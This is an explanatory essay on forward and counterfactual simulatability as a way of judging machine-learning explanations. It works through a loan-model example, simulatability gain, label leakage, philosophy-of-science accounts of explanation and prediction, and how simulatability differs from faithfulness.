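# Forward simulatability: judging explanations by whether they let people predict a model

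## What forward simulation is and how it is measured

Forward simulation is a way to test explanations of machine-learning models. Someone reads an explanation of how a model behaves, looks at an input, and predicts what the model will output. If people predict better with the explanation than without it, they probably learned something about the model from it.

A bank might use a model to approve or reject loan applications based on each applicant's debt ratio, number of late payments and average account age. A reader learns from an explanation that late payments count heavily against an applicant, debt counts a little, and account age hardly matters. The reader then sees a new applicant with low debt, old accounts and three late payments, and has to predict whether the model will approve or reject the application.

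The right answer is whatever the model does. Suppose a loan applicant would have repaid in full, but the model rejects her. The reader is correct only if they predict "reject", even if she looks like a good risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, named the task and specified that the person must simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Otherwise, the test would partly measure how much the reader knows about lending.

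### The terms

The model is the system whose outputs someone wants to explain and predict. The simulator is the person or program that predicts those outputs. An explanation is anything meant to account for the outputs, such as a list of rules, a chart or a paragraph of text.

Two kinds of explanation come up constantly. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, so for the rejected applicant it might give late payments a large negative score and account age a score near zero. LIME, a common attribution method, gets its scores by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around one input. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. (Chain of thought is something else: the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer.)

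Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It will produce sentences that sound like human reasons but may have nothing to do with the model's decision. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that people's explanations can also be plausible but unfaithful, since talk of "leadership" or "originality" in college admissions has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

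Persuasiveness is how far an explanation moves a reader to accept or trust the model's output. Many authors use "persuasiveness" and "plausibility" for the same thing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines both as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the model is correct or the explanation is faithful. It seems better to distinguish them, since a loan officer can find "three late payments" a reasonable ground for rejection and still think the bank should lend. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, uses "persuasive" more broadly, for any explanation that gives up some accuracy about the model to suit its reader. By that definition, even a decision tree cut from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it counts as a persuasive explanation.

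The last term, label leakage, means that an explanation gives away the model's output, so a simulator can predict it without understanding the model. For example, "Her late payments were too many, so the application fails" states the output directly. Numerical explanations can also leak. SHAP, another attribution method, produces scores that by definition sum to the model's prediction, so a simulator can add them up to get the answer. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a program trained on about a thousand examples reached near-perfect accuracy with SHAP scores.

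An explanation can leak the answer without being faulty, since people who explain a decision usually mention it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on one set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a set of sentence pairs. But leakage makes simulatability harder to measure, because a simulator that copies the answer from the explanation scores the same as one that has learned how the model works.

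### Two meanings of simulatability

Lipton's simulatability is a property of the model alone. A model is simulatable in his sense if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The person has the whole model, so no explanation is supplied.

This standard is demanding, and even models with a reputation for being readable can fail it. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees all become opaque when they get big enough, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than any of them. He also notes that "big" could refer to the size of the model or the length of one calculation. A decision tree makes a prediction by following one branch at each of a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree with 20 levels of questions has over a million end points, too many for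 anyone to hold in their head, but any single prediction takes only 20 steps. Whether such a tree counts as simulatable depends on which meaning of "big" one uses. What counts as "reasonable" time is also subjective, though Lipton thinks human limits are tight enough that people can only disagree by a few orders of magnitude.

Researchers can test this sense directly by having people run models by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants gave 930 answers for each of three kinds of model. They got 717 right for decision trees, 592 for logistic regressions (which add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability) and 556 for neural networks. The decision trees' lead was far too large to be due to chance. The smaller gap between logistic regressions and neural networks may have been due to chance, which fits Lipton's doubts about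 assuming that linear models are readable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's version tests the explanation. A person gets an explanation and an input, and must predict the model's output. She doesn't need to do the model's arithmetic or know what kind of model it is. One good sentence about late payments could let her predict the output of a network with millions of parameters, which she could never compute by hand. Lipton's version is an extreme case of this one, since Doshi-Velez and Kim want the evaluation to work whether the explanation is the model itself or something another method produced afterwards. If the model is a decision tree and the explanation is the full tree, the two tests are nearly the same.

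Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward simulation as a compromise between cost and relevance. The most direct way to evaluate an explanation is to test it in real use, such as with doctors diagnosing patients, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit. The cheapest way is to score a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, without involving any people. Forward simulation sits in between because it tests people, usually non-experts, on a simplified task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a simpler task in which people choose which of two explanations they think is better. That task records opinions, while the predictions people make in forward simulation can be checked against the model's output.

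Most later work on testing explanations uses "simulatability" in this second sense. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. By this measure, an explanation is good to the extent that it improves those predictions.

The word "new" in their definition marks a change from the original task, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim have a person read an explanation and predict the output for the input it explains. Hase and Bansal object that many explanations make this trivial. LIME's display, for example, can include a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the output. So in their forward test, people study explanations of one set of examples and then predict the model's outputs on a different set without seeing explanations, as in the loan test above.

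### Counterfactual simulation

The meaning of a related term, counterfactual simulation, has changed more. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, people are given an input, the model's output and an explanation, and are asked what would have to change to get a different, desired output. For example, a reader might answer that the rejected applicant would get the loan if she had no more than one late payment.

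Hase and Bansal kept the name but reversed the task. Their reader sees the original application, the rejection and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do with an altered application, perhaps with one late payment instead of three. They say they chose this version because it scales better than "soliciting creative responses".

Let f be the model, x the original input and e the explanation. In the 2017 task, the reader sees x, f(x), e and a desired output y, and has to find an input x′ such that f(x′) = y. In the 2020 task, the reader sees x, f(x), e and x′, and has to predict f(x′). The 2017 task has many possible answers, and the experimenter has to run the model on each proposed input to mark it. If the model only approves or rejects, the 2020 task has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The 2020 task is also further from what a rejected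 applicant wants to know.

The meaning began to shift before Hase and Bansal. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people hand-written rules about the food and medicine preferences of imaginary aliens. In their counterfactual task, they changed one fact and asked whether the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation would change. Doshi-Velez and Kim were both co-authors, and their 2017 definition had allowed for "related variants", so they presumably accepted the change in meaning. The later meaning has since become standard. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, defines counterfactual simulation as predicting the model's behaviour on a changed input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. The term has that meaning from here on.

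Every score depends on how the study handles explanations that have no bearing on the changed input. If the bank's explanation only mentions late payments and the altered application differs in the applicant's debt, the reader may have no idea what the model will decide. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats the reader's picture of the model as a function that returns either a predicted output or a blank, and calls the inputs for which it returns a blank "unsimulatable". Hase and Bansal require a prediction on every input, because they worry that if people can skip the hard cases, an explanation that covers only a tiny part of the model's behaviour will look excellent.

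### Simulatability gain

The basic measure is a subtraction:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without the explanation

Accuracy here means the share of inputs on which the simulator's prediction matches the model's output. Suppose a reader predicts the loan model's decisions on 100 applications. She gets 70 right without the explanation and 80 with it, so the gain is 10 percentage points.

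The 80% alone would be very weak evidence that the explanation helped, because a simulator can do well without using it. If the model approves 80% of applicants, a simulator who always predicts "approve" scores 80%. If the model is usually correct, a reader who knows about lending can predict its decisions by judging the applicants herself. In the 2022 use-case-grounded simulations, a program given no explanations predicted the model correctly 82.3% of the time after 16 examples and 88.7% after 1,000. If a program given explanations had scored 85%, the explanations might have helped after 16 examples, but after 1,000 it would have done worse than the program without them.

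Hase and Bansal deal with the second shortcut by balancing the test inputs so that the model is right on exactly half of them. Someone who always gives the true answer then scores only 50%, but the baseline can still be higher than that. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their inputs in the same way and gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. These simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. Even if they matched the model on all of the 50 inputs in every 100 that it got right, they must also have matched it on at least 20 of the 50 that it got wrong. They therefore matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes without any information about the model, presumably because they tend to make similar ones.

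The result also depends on what the simulator sees in the "without" condition. Hase and colleagues give the simulator only the input. Hase and Bansal show people the same worked examples in both conditions and add explanations only in the "with" condition. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests counterfactual simulation and gives its baseline simulator the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. Each choice is defensible, but a 10-point gain over the input alone is a different finding from a 10-point gain over worked examples.

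The same gain can also mean more or less depending on where the baseline sits. Going from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, while going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth. Mayne and colleagues therefore also report a normalised gain, which divides the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan reader, that is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.33. A score of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the reader. The score is unstable when the baseline is high, because the divisor is then tiny. Mayne and colleagues found plain gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points for the self-explanations of 18 language models.

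A gain is also a net figure. The loan reader's 10 extra correct predictions could mean that the explanation fixed 10 wrong predictions and caused no new errors, or that it fixed 15 and caused 5. A bank might care a lot about those 5 new errors.

A sample of 100 predictions is also small. If two groups of readers each made 100 independent predictions, one group with the explanation and one without, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gain would be about 12 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. Having the same reader predict the same applications twice narrows the margin to roughly 8.5 points in the 15-and-5 case, but if the readers are people, some of the improvement may come from practice.

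Even a large and well-measured gain answers only the first of three questions that one can ask about an explanation:

| Question | Property | What a "yes" looks like for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reader predict the model? | Simulatability | The reader foresees more of the model's decisions with the explanation than without it |
| Is the account true of the model? | Faithfulness | Late payments really did produce the rejection |
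| Does it convince the reader? | Persuasiveness | The reader accepts the rejection, whether or not it was correct |

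## Whether predicting a model amounts to understanding it

People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the model, so a simulatability gain is only interesting if prediction and understanding go together. The argument that they do is short:

1. A good explanation of a model gives its reader some understanding of the model.
2. Someone who understands a model has more accurate expectations about what it will do in new cases.
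3. So a good explanation of a model improves its reader's predictions.

If the argument works, an explanation that never improves anyone's predictions is a bad one. But researchers usually want to reason in the other direction, from a gain of 10 points, for example, to the conclusion that readers understood something. That inference also assumes that people who get better at predicting a model have come to understand it better, which is much easier to dispute.

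The first premise is fairly safe if "understanding" means understanding the model rather than its subject. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they got more aggressive treatment. A reader who knows about this pattern can predict the model's outputs for asthmatic patients, but would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people.

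Some people want explanations for other purposes. Lipton suggests that if the law gives people a right to an explanation, the explanation should offer some way of contesting the decision. A rejected loan applicant may only want to know whether the bank counted a late payment that she never made, not how the model treats anyone else. But she still needs to make one prediction, that the model would approve her if the bank corrected its records.

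### Explanation as prediction after the fact

The second premise has a long history in the philosophy of science. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions that held at the time. For the loan model, the law could be that the model rejects everyone with more than two late payments, and the condition could be that an applicant has three. Together they entail that the model rejects her. The paper held that explanation and prediction differ only in whether someone makes this deduction after the event or before it, and that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

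By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. Hempel and Oppenheim's example is a car that overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright. "The model rejected her because of her three late payments" is incomplete in the same way. It gives no rule, so a reader predicting the next decision has to guess whether two late payments would also lead to rejection.

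The philosopher Michael Scriven thought such explanations were adequate without any addition. In his example, someone's knee hits a desk and an inkwell tips over. The knock explains the spill even though nobody has stated a law about knees and inkwells. Hempel replied that the explanation implicitly claims that such a law exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* raises the problem that if the people who use an explanation don't know the law behind it, the law can't be what gives them understanding. This seems right, and it is a reason to test explanations on readers through forward simulation, where a rule that readers never grasp doesn't improve an explanation's score.

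Hempel wrote in 1965 that an explanation shows that the event "was to be expected", and that in this sense it lets people understand why the event happened. This is a very strong form of the second premise, because it says that understanding consists in correct expectation, while the premise only requires that understanding result in it.

### The counterexamples

The symmetry thesis claims that every explanation could have been a prediction and that every successful prediction could have been an explanation. Salmon (1989) goes through the standard counterexamples to both claims. Each counterexample has a counterpart in machine learning.

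The first is the barometer. A sharp drop in its reading usually means a storm is coming, but the drop doesn't explain the storm, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Now suppose the bank posts a reminder letter whenever a customer pays late, and keeps a copy in the customer's file. The loan model never sees these letters. Someone tells a reader that "the model rejects people with a lot of reminder letters", and her predictions improve a great deal, because late payments cause both the letters and the rejections. The explanation produces a large simulatability gain even though it gives her a false belief about the model.

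Given the sun's position, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but only the first calculation explains its result. A reader of a leaky explanation reasons in the second direction, inferring the model's decision from wording that the decision shaped.

Both cases count against treating a gain as proof of understanding. Scriven's paresis case is a problem for the original argument. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only if the syphilis is untreated, so untreated syphilis explains why a man has paresis. Yet only about 25% of people with untreated syphilis develop it, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

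Suppose the loan model judges 100 applicants, 40 of whom have late payments. It rejects 10 of those 40 and approves everyone else, so late payments are part of the true explanation of every rejection. But a reader who learns this should still predict "approve" for everyone, because even an applicant with late payments has a 75% chance of approval. She gets 90 out of 100 right, the same as she would have without the explanation if she knew that the model approves most people. The simulatability gain is zero, although she has learned something true and important about the model.

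Much of this problem comes from asking for a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose the reader instead gives a probability of rejection, and the researcher scores her by the average squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for a rejection, 0 for an approval), so a lower score is better. Without the explanation, her best answer is 10% for everyone, which scores 0.09. With it, she can answer 25% for the 40 applicants with late payments and 0% for the other 60, which scores 0.075. The explanation therefore improves her expectations, but a test that only counts correct guesses does not detect the improvement.

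Salmon points out that the paresis case does not count against explanations that are full deductions from exceptionless laws, since a valid argument always supports its conclusion. Similarly, a complete and correct account of a deterministic model would allow perfect prediction, at least by someone who could do the calculations. But explanations that people can read are nearly always partial, and language models' outputs are often partly random, so cases where an explanation gives the outcome a low probability will be common in practice.

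Salmon concluded instead from such cases that a good explanation of an uncertain event has to cite something that changes the event's probability, whether or not it makes the event likely. Almost all colds clear up within a week, so "he took vitamin C" doesn't explain a quick recovery, however reliably recovery follows the vitamin. Salmon says one needs a control group that doesn't get a treatment to find out whether the treatment makes a difference.

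The simulatability gain also depends on a control group, but the study withholds an explanation from that group, whereas a medical trial withholds the vitamin itself. If the bank removed the reminder letters from half its files, it would find that the letters have no effect on the model. A study that told half the readers about the letters would correctly find that the information helps them predict the model. A control group of readers therefore does not address the barometer problem.

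### A weaker link between explaining and predicting

Most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that they then went too far and dropped prediction almost entirely from their theories of explanation. Even Hempel, in the 1965 reprint of his paper with Oppenheim, cut a paragraph saying that "potential predictive force" is what makes scientific explanation important.

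Douglas wants to restore a weaker link between explanation and prediction. She thinks the symmetry thesis failed because it required an explanation to predict the event it explains. On her view, a scientific explanation only has to help people make further predictions, which they can then check. Explaining paresis by untreated syphilis meets this requirement. A doctor can't use the explanation to predict which patient will develop paresis, but can use it to predict that people who never had syphilis won't develop it and that treating the infection early will prevent it.

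This is close to the change Hase and Bansal made when they began testing readers on new inputs instead of the ones the explanations were about. Douglas also gives a reason to trust new cases more, taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). A scientist who already knows a result can adjust a theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing, but can't do this with results nobody has seen yet. Similarly, someone who explains a single rejection can always find something in the application that sounds like a reason, but finding a reason that also fits the next 50 decisions is much harder.

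Another argument for prediction is that the simplest alternative, asking people whether they understand something, is unreliable. Douglas cites work by the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that the feeling of understanding can come entirely from overconfidence and hindsight. Once people know how something turned out, they settle on a story about it that they might never have come up with in advance. Unlike this feeling, predictions can turn out to be wrong. This supports a modest form of the second premise, that understanding should improve people's expectations about something, though not necessarily about the case that the explanation was for.

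### What if things had been different

The barometer and flagpole examples both suggest that explanation is connected to causes. James Woodward developed this idea in an influential 2003 book, which treated an explanation as an answer to "what if things had been different" questions. An explanation must identify factors that would change the outcome if someone intervened to change them, and it must show how the outcome would change.

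Asking what an intervention would change deals with the counterexamples. Holding the barometer's needle in place doesn't stop the storm. Lengthening the flagpole lengthens its shadow, but tilting the ground to lengthen the shadow doesn't change the flagpole. Removing the reminder letters from a file doesn't change the loan model's decision.

The paresis case is also no longer a puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* gives rough conditions, in Woodward's spirit, under which a cause can explain an outcome that it doesn't make certain. Both must occur, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, and the cause must give the outcome some chance of happening on other occasions. (The conditions assume that no backup cause would have produced the same outcome.) A patient with paresis would not have it if he had never had syphilis, so syphilis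 explains it, even though the chance of paresis was only 25%.

If Woodward is right, researchers should prefer tests on deliberately changed inputs to tests on ordinary ones. Suppose late payments and reminder letters are either both present or both absent in 95 of every 100 ordinary files. One reader predicts rejections from late payments and another from letters. They can disagree on at most 5 files in 100, so their accuracy can differ by at most 5 percentage points, which a small study would struggle to detect. Suppose the researcher then takes 100 files of applicants whom the model rejected for late payments, deletes the late payments and leaves the letters in. The first reader predicts "approve" for all 100 files and the second predicts "reject" for all of them, so their accuracy differs by 100 percentage points.

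This kind of test is also unusually easy to run on models, because a researcher can try as many altered inputs as she likes, whereas nobody can rerun a storm with a different atmosphere. Counterfactual simulation roughly tests whether an explanation helps people answer Woodward's question of what would have happened if things had been different.

The test has some limits. No real bank has an applicant with no late payments and six reminder letters, so a reader's score on such files is weak evidence of how well she would do with ordinary ones. The researcher also chooses what to change, and can make an explanation look good by changing only things that it mentions. If most of the changes leave the model's output the same, a reader can score well by always predicting the original output. And changed inputs can't distinguish between two models that always give the same outputs but calculate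 them differently. To tell them apart, one would have to intervene on the parts inside the model.

### Seeing the consequences without the calculation

Woodward's account is about what an explanation has to contain, whereas Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) were more interested in what the person who has it can do. They proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as fast-moving particles can see without an equation that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. Douglas uses their account to distinguish useful understanding from the mere feeling of understanding that worries Trout.

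This criterion is very different from Lipton's strict simulatability, which requires a person to step through every calculation in the model. A clerk with a calculator could work out a small neural network's output correctly every time without being able to say in advance which way it would come out. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, the clerk doesn't understand the network. A colleague who has never done the arithmetic but knows that the output hardly ever depends on account age understands it at least a little.

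A test of understanding should therefore include qualitative questions, such as whether an applicant's score will go up or down if her debt doubles, and whether that change will matter more or less if she also has late payments. On this view, a reader who can answer these questions understands more than one who can only reproduce a score to two decimal places.

Whether a theory is intelligible also depends on who is using it. Under the later version of the criterion, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible "for scientists (in context C)", and their skills are a large part of that context. A table of regression weights could be intelligible to a statistician but useless to most loan applicants. So a simulatability gain depends on both the explanation and the type of reader, and a gain among graduate students is weak evidence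 that other readers would benefit.

In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. He makes intelligibility the crucial condition, not truth, to allow for the idealised and even fictional models that scientists routinely use. This is awkward for people who want explanations to be true. If he is right, prediction and understanding are about as closely connected as they could be, but only because he has weakened the connection between understanding and truth. The reader who predicts rejections from reminder letters might then count as understanding the loan model, at least until somebody changes the letters. It seems better to say that she has a useful rule of thumb but is wrong about how the model works.

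### Practice without understanding

People can also learn to predict things without any explanation. Salmon mentions that long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the moon without knowing why tides happened. He also describes someone who has tried many figs from one tree, found them all tasteless, and warns a friend about the next one. The prediction is reasonable, even though it involves no theory of why the figs are tasteless. A clerk who has watched the loan model make 5,000 decisions could be in the same position, able to predict its decisions very well but unable to say why it makes them.

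The usual reply is that simulatability gain already accounts for this. If both groups of readers have seen the same examples, subtracting one group's score from the other's removes the effect of practice. This is a good reply to one particular mistake, crediting an explanation for what its readers learned from examples. It doesn't apply to studies that give the explanation group more examples, or more time with the same ones, because familiarity alone can improve people's predictions.

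But the baseline only removes the effect of practice that both groups share, so a gain over it doesn't show that the explanation added understanding. Suppose the "explanation" is a list of 500 more decisions by the model. Readers who study it will probably predict better than readers who don't, but only because they have had more practice. A hint about reminder letters would produce a gain in the same way.

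A high baseline can also hide a gain in understanding. The experienced clerk may already predict 95% of the model's decisions, so even an excellent explanation that shows her why the model makes them can raise her accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. A beginner who starts at 60% could gain far more from a much worse explanation.

A better way to separate practice from understanding is to test people where practice stops helping. The sailors could predict tides in waters they knew, but they couldn't have said what would happen if the moon were twice as heavy, which can be worked out from Newton's theory. Similarly, the clerk should predict poorly on combinations of features that never came up in her 5,000 cases, while a reader who knows how the model weighs those features should do better. The practice objection therefore supports the same kind of test as Woodward's account, with the added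 requirement that the changed inputs be unlike the examples people have already seen.

Someone who could predict a model correctly on every possible input would resemble a demon that philosophers have argued about, which knows every fact and can predict everything. Douglas reports that in 1978 Salmon thought we would still want explanations even with such powers, because we would want to know about the mechanisms that produce events. Salmon later wrote that the demon "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'". Douglas argues that people need explanations because, unlike the demon, they can't hold all the facts in their heads, and an explanation makes a complicated world manageable enough to think about. No human reader gets near perfect prediction of a large model, so it is always possible for a reader to predict well in the cases a researcher happened to test and still not understand the model.

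### Models that are better than their readers

The last objection is that some models are too good for anyone to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has made this argument using chess. He credits the underlying idea to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write realistic characters much smarter than himself. If a person could predict every move of a chess engine, she could play as well as the engine by making those moves herself. So if the engine is much better than she is, she can't predict all its moves. Strict simulatability then seems to rule out every model that is better at its task than the person trying to predict it, including many of the models people most want explained.

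The objection holds against a requirement of perfect prediction, but a simulatability gain only requires people to predict the model better with an explanation than without one. A club player might correctly guess 30% of a chess engine's moves without help and 36% after reading about how it evaluates positions. She has learned something about the engine, even though she still plays far worse than it does.

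Counterfactual simulation is easier still, because the reader doesn't have to find the engine's move. Suppose the engine gives up its queen, and the explanation is that the sacrifice works because one of Black's own pawns blocks the king's only escape. The researcher moves that pawn and asks the reader whether the engine would still give up its queen. A reader who would never have thought of the sacrifice can see that it no longer works. She might have seen this without the explanation, so the test still needs a baseline.

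Another option is to predict something coarser than the exact output, which is how people understand each other. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the forms of transparency he defines, yet most people can predict quite a lot about their colleagues. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out that someone who can't predict a strong chess engine's moves can still be very confident that it will win.

Predicting that a strong chess engine will beat an amateur is too easy to be much use in testing explanations. Anyone who knows the engine is strong will predict this, so an explanation wouldn't improve the prediction. The same prediction also applies to every strong engine, so it reveals nothing specific to this one. Predictions about kinds of behaviour are more informative. A reader might learn that an engine tends to exchange pieces when it is ahead, or that it will give up a pawn to keep its king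 safe, and other engines might not do either. Researchers should choose the kinds of behaviour before the test, because it's always possible to find a description of a model's behaviour vague enough for readers to get right.

Predicting errors seems more promising. A person doesn't need to be better than a model overall to know where it goes wrong. If an engine only looks 10 moves ahead, a reader who knows this can expect it to misjudge positions where the danger is 15 moves ahead, even if she would lose almost every game to it. She can also use such predictions to decide when to ignore the model's advice. But a prediction that the model will be wrong can only be scored if somebody can tell whether its answer is right.

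One could instead keep the demand for exact prediction and give the reader more time. A model would then be understandable if a person could study it for a few hours and afterwards run it herself with a pen and blank paper, however long that took. Many chess programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and a person could learn the search procedure in an afternoon and carry it out by hand over several years. She couldn't do this with a neural network, because she couldn't memorise its weights, but she couldn't memorise a large decision tree either. If she may learn a recipe instead of the finished model, a neural network has one too: start from these random numbers and train on this data in this way. Given the data, she could in principle follow that recipe on paper and end up with the same network, with no idea why it does anything. The proposal mostly measures whether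 a procedure has a short description, which is worth knowing, but following a short procedure for years is not much like understanding the moves it produces.

Finally, a model can be better than people and still be simple. A rule can be very hard to find but very easy to use once someone states it, like the combination of a safe. Training could find a short rule for loan decisions that no loan officer had thought of and that makes better decisions than any of them. Once the officers read the rule, they can apply it and predict the model perfectly. The chess argument doesn't account for this possibility because it rests on comparing the model with what the reader can do before she gets the explanation.

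A large neural network that recognises images or writes text probably has no equivalent rule that fits on a page, so a short rule can at best agree with it most of the time. A rule that matches the model on 90 inputs out of 100 would give readers a large simulatability gain on many tasks. But people often look for an explanation because the model has done something unexpected, and then there is a good chance that the input is one of the 10 where the rule and the model disagree.

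## How simulatability differs from faithfulness

An explanation can improve people's predictions of a model without being true of the model, and it can be true without improving anyone's predictions.

Suppose a loan model looks only at postcodes, rejecting applicants from some and approving everyone else. The bank's explanation is that the model rejects people with low incomes. This is false, but most people with low incomes live in the rejected postcodes, so a reader who trusts the explanation predicts 90 of every 100 decisions correctly. If she would have got 70 right without it, the simulatability gain is 20 percentage points.

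Now a researcher edits 100 applications so that income and postcode always conflict. The reader still goes by income and gets all 100 wrong. Random guessing would get about 50 right, so the explanation's gain over guessing is now about −50 points, even though only the applications have changed.

The test can distinguish the income rule from the postcode rule only on applications where they give different decisions. If these make up a share c of the test applications, a reader who uses the wrong rule has an accuracy of 1 − c, while a reader who knows the true rule scores 100%.

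A researcher can use the explanation alone to design a test that shows it is false, even if she doesn't know that the model uses postcodes. She picks applicants whose decisions fit the explanation, such as people with low incomes whom the model rejected, and changes only their incomes. The reader predicts that every decision will flip, but none does. To find out what the model uses instead, the researcher has to change things that the explanation doesn't mention, such as age, occupation and postcode, one at a time. The reader expects none of these changes to matter, but is wrong about the postcode.

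For the opposite case, suppose the model is a large neural network and the explanation is a complete list of its weights. No explanation could be more accurate, but a person can't do the calculations and has to guess. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* uses this example and calls the weights perfectly faithful but hardly simulatable. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) write instead that copying the weights would allow "perfect simulation but minimal model comprehension", because they have in mind a simulator that can run the weights rather than a person. So a simulatability score depends on the simulator as well as the test inputs, but neither affects whether postcode or income produced a rejection.

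### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation he takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, he may be worse off than with no explanation.

They also reject human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare the others with. People can only rate how reasonable an explanation seems. Most people would probably find income a more reasonable ground than postcode for refusing a loan, so their ratings would favour the bank's false explanation.

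Measuring how well people do a task with the model's help doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

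The example is about when to rely on a model, but similar explanations would also score well on a carelessly designed simulation test. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the reader knows which is right. Once she notices that the explanations highlight words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong, she can predict the model's answers perfectly. This is a form of label leakage, and it wouldn't help her in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where the new inputs come without explanations.

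Jacovi and Goldberg include forward simulation in their survey of faithfulness tests. Unlike a rating, a prediction can turn out to be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the test to an assumption behind much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's is unfaithful. If a computer can run the explanation, as it can a list of rules, researchers can count how often it agrees with the model. Otherwise people have to turn it into predictions, as they do in forward simulation.

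Jacovi and Goldberg set out this assumption without defending it, and half of it is doubtful. An explanation that gives the wrong decisions can't be a complete and accurate account of the model, but one that gives the right decisions could still be false. The test may have left out the inputs that would expose it, or two different calculations may always give the same results. So a wrong prediction is stronger evidence against an explanation than a right one is for it, provided the reader applied the explanation correctly.

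Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn." A readable explanation is an approximation that leaves out much of what the model does, so the two will always differ on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough can find such an input and declare the explanation unfaithful. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions, or for some kinds of input but not others.

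The model used postcodes for all 100 applicants, so the bank's explanation is unfaithful for every decision, including the 90 that the reader predicted correctly. A different model might go by income for people with jobs and by postcode for people without. If 90 of 100 applicants have jobs, the explanation "the model goes by income" is true for only those 90. On an ordinary test, the explanation scores at least 90% for either model. But if the researcher changes only incomes, it scores 0% for the postcode model and about 90% for the mixed one.

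### What a good score means

Researchers who use simulation tests disagree about how the results relate to faithfulness. Mills and colleagues make the fairly cautious claim that simulatability is necessary for an explanation to be both faithful and complete, where "complete" means covering all of the model's behaviour. They argue that such an explanation would, by definition, let someone predict what the model does on new inputs, so an explanation that doesn't help with prediction must be unfaithful or incomplete.

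The argument applies only to complete explanations, because an explanation can name a real cause of the model's decisions and still leave the reader's best guess unchanged, as in the paresis case. It also assumes that the simulator can use the explanation. The list of weights is faithful and complete but doesn't help a person. If an explanation produces no gain, it might be false, too partial to change the reader's guesses, or too hard for the reader to use.

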